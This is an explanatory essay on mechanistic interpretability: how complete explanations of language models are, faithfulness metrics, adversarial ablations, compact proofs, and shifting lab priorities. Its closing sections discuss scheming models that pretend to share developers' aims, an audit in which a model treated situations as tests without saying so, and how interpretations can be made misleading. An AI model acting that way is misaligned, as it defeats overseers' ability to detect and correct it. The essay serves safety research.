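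When measured by head, attention to the previous token in the model's second layer comes mainly from one head, which places about 60 percent of its attention there, while four of the other five contribute at least weakly. In the new units, a single pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, produces most of this behavior. Both are active on nearly every token and have substantial weights in several heads. Their combined effect on attention is strongest between nearby tokens.

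Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing the query subcomponents one at a time. Only removing the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. That test doesn't isolate the pair's effect, because the same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation. They also subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts. Attention to recent tokens then fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them.

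This is strong evidence that the heads share one mechanism that determines where they attend. But both tests measure attention rather than the model's predictions, and the pair does not determine what information the heads move. The heads read from largely different parts of the residual stream, with about as much overlap as random matrices would have. The layer has 226 value subcomponents and 97 output subcomponents in use, so the copying may still involve many pieces. The example shows that counting by head can split one mechanism into several, but it concerns a prominent behavior in one layer and doesn't measure how much of a long tail would merge in the same way.

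### What the decomposition leaves unexplained

The new units reproduce the model well when all of them are active, but less well when only the important ones are. The last column of the table gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss, nats per token | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
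| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping every subcomponent with any estimated importance adds 0.23 nats to the loss. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so this increase is about 3 percent of the model's improvement over guessing. But the model needed the last 88 percent of its training compute to lower its loss by the final 0.23 nats. The gap could come from many small mechanisms learned late in training or from errors in the decomposition, and the loss figures aren't enough to tell which.

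The decomposition is also only partly robust to damaging combinations of removals. A 20-step search for the worst combination gives a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's output, but a 160-step search gives 25, at which point the output has little in common with the original.

The number of subcomponents needed for a single prediction depends heavily on how strict the removal test is. After "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed all but six subcomponents, the probability rose to 0.90. These six form two paths, one carrying information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb. But when the researchers used an adversarial search to choose which other subcomponents to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six could not suppress paths that favor other words.

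The circuit grew from 6 subcomponents to 150 when it was required to withstand such combinations. The worst combination found still lowered the probability to 0.44, so the larger circuit remains incomplete by this test. It could also include more than the model normally uses, since an adversarial search can combine small interference effects in ways that ordinary text never does.

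## How much faithfulness an explanation needs

Six subcomponents are enough to show why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", but even 150 are too few to guarantee that prediction. The choice between the shorter and longer list depends on what a researcher wants the explanation for, so people who agree about what the tail contains can still disagree about whether leaving it out is a flaw.

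### Choosing a precision scale

An explanation can be too coarse or too detailed. A table of which words tend to follow which already accounts for most of a language model's improvement over random guessing, but it doesn't explain how the model works. An explanation that reproduces every output exactly, on the other hand, has to include accidents of the training text and of the random starting weights.

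The argument for stopping before an explanation reproduces every effect is that each mechanism has a precision scale, an effect size below which details are no longer part of the mechanism. An explanation that also reproduced those smaller effects would include more than it should.

Usefulness alone can't set this scale. A network with spare capacity can memorize single training examples, and each one lowers the training loss slightly. Other mechanisms fall between memorization and general rules, such as one that completes a quotation found on a few dozen web pages. One option is to compare what a mechanism contributes with how much of the network it takes up. Suppose a model's mechanisms for predicting names in stories lower its loss by 1.00 nats in total:

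| Mechanism | Total gain, nats | Parameters used | Gain per 1,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a name that has already appeared | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Prefer common names | 0.12 | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 50 rules, each for one book series | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 memorized sentences | 0.03 | 30,000 | 0.001 |

With a cutoff of 0.05 nats per 1,000 parameters, only copying and the preference for common names remain. These two effects explain 92 percent of the original model's gain and all of the gain in a model without the other effects. Explaining 99 percent of the original model's gain would require adding all 50 book rules and 2,000 of the memorized sentences.

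In a real model, a researcher could approximate such a cutoff by degrading the weights. The procedure mixes random steps with ordinary training steps until the loss settles at a chosen, slightly higher level. In theory, this destroys the mechanisms that contribute little for their size and spares the efficient ones. If the explanation of a behavior is nearly complete in the degraded model, the part that was missing in the original model was finer detail.

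In practice the separation is unlikely to be this clean. Real mechanisms probably don't have a wide gap in efficiency like the one between 0.12 and 0.005, and the noise will partly damage the ones a researcher wants to keep. The noise also changes every weight a little, which could add its own tail of small effects. A more basic problem is that the cutoff depends on average loss, so a mechanism that matters on one prompt in a million is among the first removed, even if it is the one somebody is worried about.

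### The dispute over 99 percent

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Nanda, 2023), a debate about what the field had achieved, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argued that explanations which recover well under 99 percent of a model's performance miss most of what makes a strong model strong. They roughly estimated that replacing GPT-4 with an explanation that captures less than 98 percent of its improvement over simple word statistics would reduce its performance to that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that captures 90 percent might cover only abilities that much weaker models share, which are not the ones that raise safety concerns.

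Nanda found the point compelling but didn't accept the threshold. He suspected that GPT-4 is much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere, so researchers could study those places directly. He also expected models to consist of many dull heuristics that interact in messy ways, which would make 99 percent extremely hard to reach. Some of the shortfall might come from the ablations, since they put the model in unusual states. The critics saw no reason to blame the ablations when the explanation could be wrong.

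Nanda's best example of a well-understood component was L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logits of names it attends to. On ordinary text, restricting the head to suppressing words that have already appeared preserves 77 percent of its effect on the loss. Restricting it to a more specific account of what determines where it attends preserves only 30 to 40 percent. The critics considered neither account close to a complete explanation.

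Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Nanda agreed on a test relevant to their dispute. A researcher would take a task that only large models can do, such as hard exam questions, and look for a small circuit that preserves 80 percent of the large model's advantage over a small model. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected the attempt to fail. Nanda was more hopeful, but he was not confident, partly because factual knowledge is probably spread over many MLP layers.

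In the comments, John Wentworth called 99 percent a reasonable everyday standard and urged researchers to keep working on the unexplained remainder until they reach it. Another commenter replied that existing methods reach 99 percent only by including a large fraction of the model, and guessed that better methods wouldn't change this because the models are messy. Elimadi's IOI curve, where reaching 95 percent takes up to half the edges, fits the claim about existing methods. The adversarially trained models are some evidence against the guess about better methods, at least for models trained differently.

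The 99 percent figure applies to an explanation of a whole model on general text, while most faithfulness curves cover one narrow behavior that the model performs almost perfectly. The figure therefore doesn't carry over directly to circuits. If a circuit has 90 percent faithfulness on IOI, the missing 10 percent doesn't correspond to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

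The figures in the debate are shares of recovered loss:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

An explanation looks better when it is compared with a worse baseline. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, and replacing part of it with an explanation raises the loss to 2.2.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
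| Uniform guessing | 10.8 | 98% |
| Word frequencies | 7.0 | 96% |
| Prediction from the previous word | 5.0 | 93% |
| A smaller language model | 2.4 | 50% |

The missing 0.2 nats can also correspond to a large difference in training compute. Suppose no model can get below 1.6 nats on this text, and the loss above that floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. The original model is 0.4 nats above the floor, and the version with the explanation is 0.6 nats above it. Increasing the excess loss by half corresponds to dividing the compute by 1.5^(1/0.15), or about 15. The version with the explanation therefore recovers 98 percent of the loss but performs like a model trained with about 7 percent of the compute.

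Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) then available into a language model's residual stream usually reduced the model's performance to what less than a tenth or a hundredth of its training compute would have achieved. He pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, though both look the same on a linear scale. Nanda replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find for most models, and that an SAE can still be useful even if it degrades performance this much.

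*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their MLP neurons on each token. In the invented model above, a 2.9 percent rise would add 0.058 nats. That is 0.7 percent of the improvement over uniform guessing, but it has the same effect on the loss as cutting the training compute by about 60 percent.

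Faithfulness also depends on a baseline, the model's output on the corrupted prompt. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.5 on IOI and a circuit produces 3.0. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names and gives −3.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 93 percent. If it uses a third name and gives 0, the faithfulness is 86 percent, although the circuit falls short of the model by the same 0.5. Two studies that both stop at 90 percent faithfulness may therefore require different degrees of accuracy.

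### When small errors add up

Small omissions matter most to someone who wants a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations into proofs that a model reaches a certain accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

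Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average. A proof is compact if it takes much less computation than this. Gross and colleagues produced one by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers and showing that the other cases follow. It took about four million times less computation and guaranteed at least 95.3 percent accuracy. Shorter proofs, which relied on more of the explanation of how the model works, guaranteed about 70 percent at best.

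The guarantee weakens because a proof has to hold even if the unexplained parts take the values that most reduce the model's performance, rather than their usual ones. Gross and colleagues call substituting these worst-case values pessimal ablation.

One attempted proof failed even though the explanation behind it was nearly exact. In the matrix that sets the head's attention, the pattern that favors larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. This matrix is a product of other matrices, and Gross and colleagues approximated each of those by its own strongest pattern. Each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

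A long tail of small effects creates the same difficulty. Suppose 1,000 unexplained components can each change a logit difference by 0.01 in either direction. Their combined effect is typically about 0.3 if the signs are random, but in the worst case it is 10, nearly three times what is needed to overturn a lead of 3.5. Contributions that cancel drop out of Oskin's net count, but a proof has to allow for the sum of their absolute sizes unless it also shows that they cancel on every input.

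Later work extended the approach to modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better bounds in those cases, and that the main obstacle in larger models is writing the proofs, which researchers had done by hand. Automating the proofs would not stop the errors from compounding. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, so that leaving out the tail would matter much less.

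### What each purpose calls for

Faithfulness of 80 or 85 percent is usually enough to find the main mechanism. Wang and colleagues identified the name mover heads and the heads that influence them using a circuit with 87 percent faithfulness, and adding the thousands of edges needed to bring it closer to 100 percent is unlikely to change that account. Testing whether the intact model uses the mechanism would add more confidence than raising the percentage, because pruning can produce accurate circuits that follow a different rule from the intact model.

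Predicting behavior on new inputs is more demanding, and average faithfulness is the wrong measure for it. Suppose a circuit's logit difference misses the model's by a random amount on each prompt, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its average faithfulness is 100 percent. When one name leads by 3.5 in the model, the circuit practically always picks the same name. When the lead is 0.5, the circuit picks the other name 16 percent of the time, and when it is 0.1, 42 percent. For the circuit to disagree with the model on fewer than 1 percent of prompts with a lead of 0.5, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.2. The required precision therefore depends on how small the model's leads are, and researchers need to check it prompt by prompt on inputs they didn't use to find the circuit.

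No average faithfulness score is high enough to rule out a rare behavior. If a model does something harmful on one prompt in 100,000, an explanation that is perfect everywhere else and wrong there still scores 99.999 percent. A random test set of 10,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing no such prompt. Deliberate searches for bad cases can help, but they also reveal how easily an explanation can fail. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that interpretable replacement networks are fragile, and warns that an adversary could use this to make an interpretation misleading.

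Shlegeris and Greenblatt were most concerned about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. If an explanation leaves out most of a model's components, those components could contain the scheming. They doubted that even a complete, readable description would show whether a model was scheming, because parts that look harmless individually might produce it together. Nanda agreed that listing every feature in a model to show that none is deceptive would need something like 99.9 percent.

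Finding evidence that a model is scheming is much easier than ruling scheming out. A single internal signal that leads to a reproducible example of bad behavior is informative even if we don't understand the rest of the model.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into partial tools like these. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim used to be to fully understand neural networks' mechanisms by breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proven difficult, and since December 2026 the team's stated focus has been work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

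Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes behaved badly, including in cyber exploits against real systems. Such an investigation can succeed by identifying what drove one decision, without tracing the thousands of small effects that a complete account would include.

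*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial tool for translating a model's activations into text. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, so the findings didn't depend on the translation being complete.

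Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both decisions are about which research will produce useful results soonest, so they aren't evidence that the tail is unimportant to how the models work.
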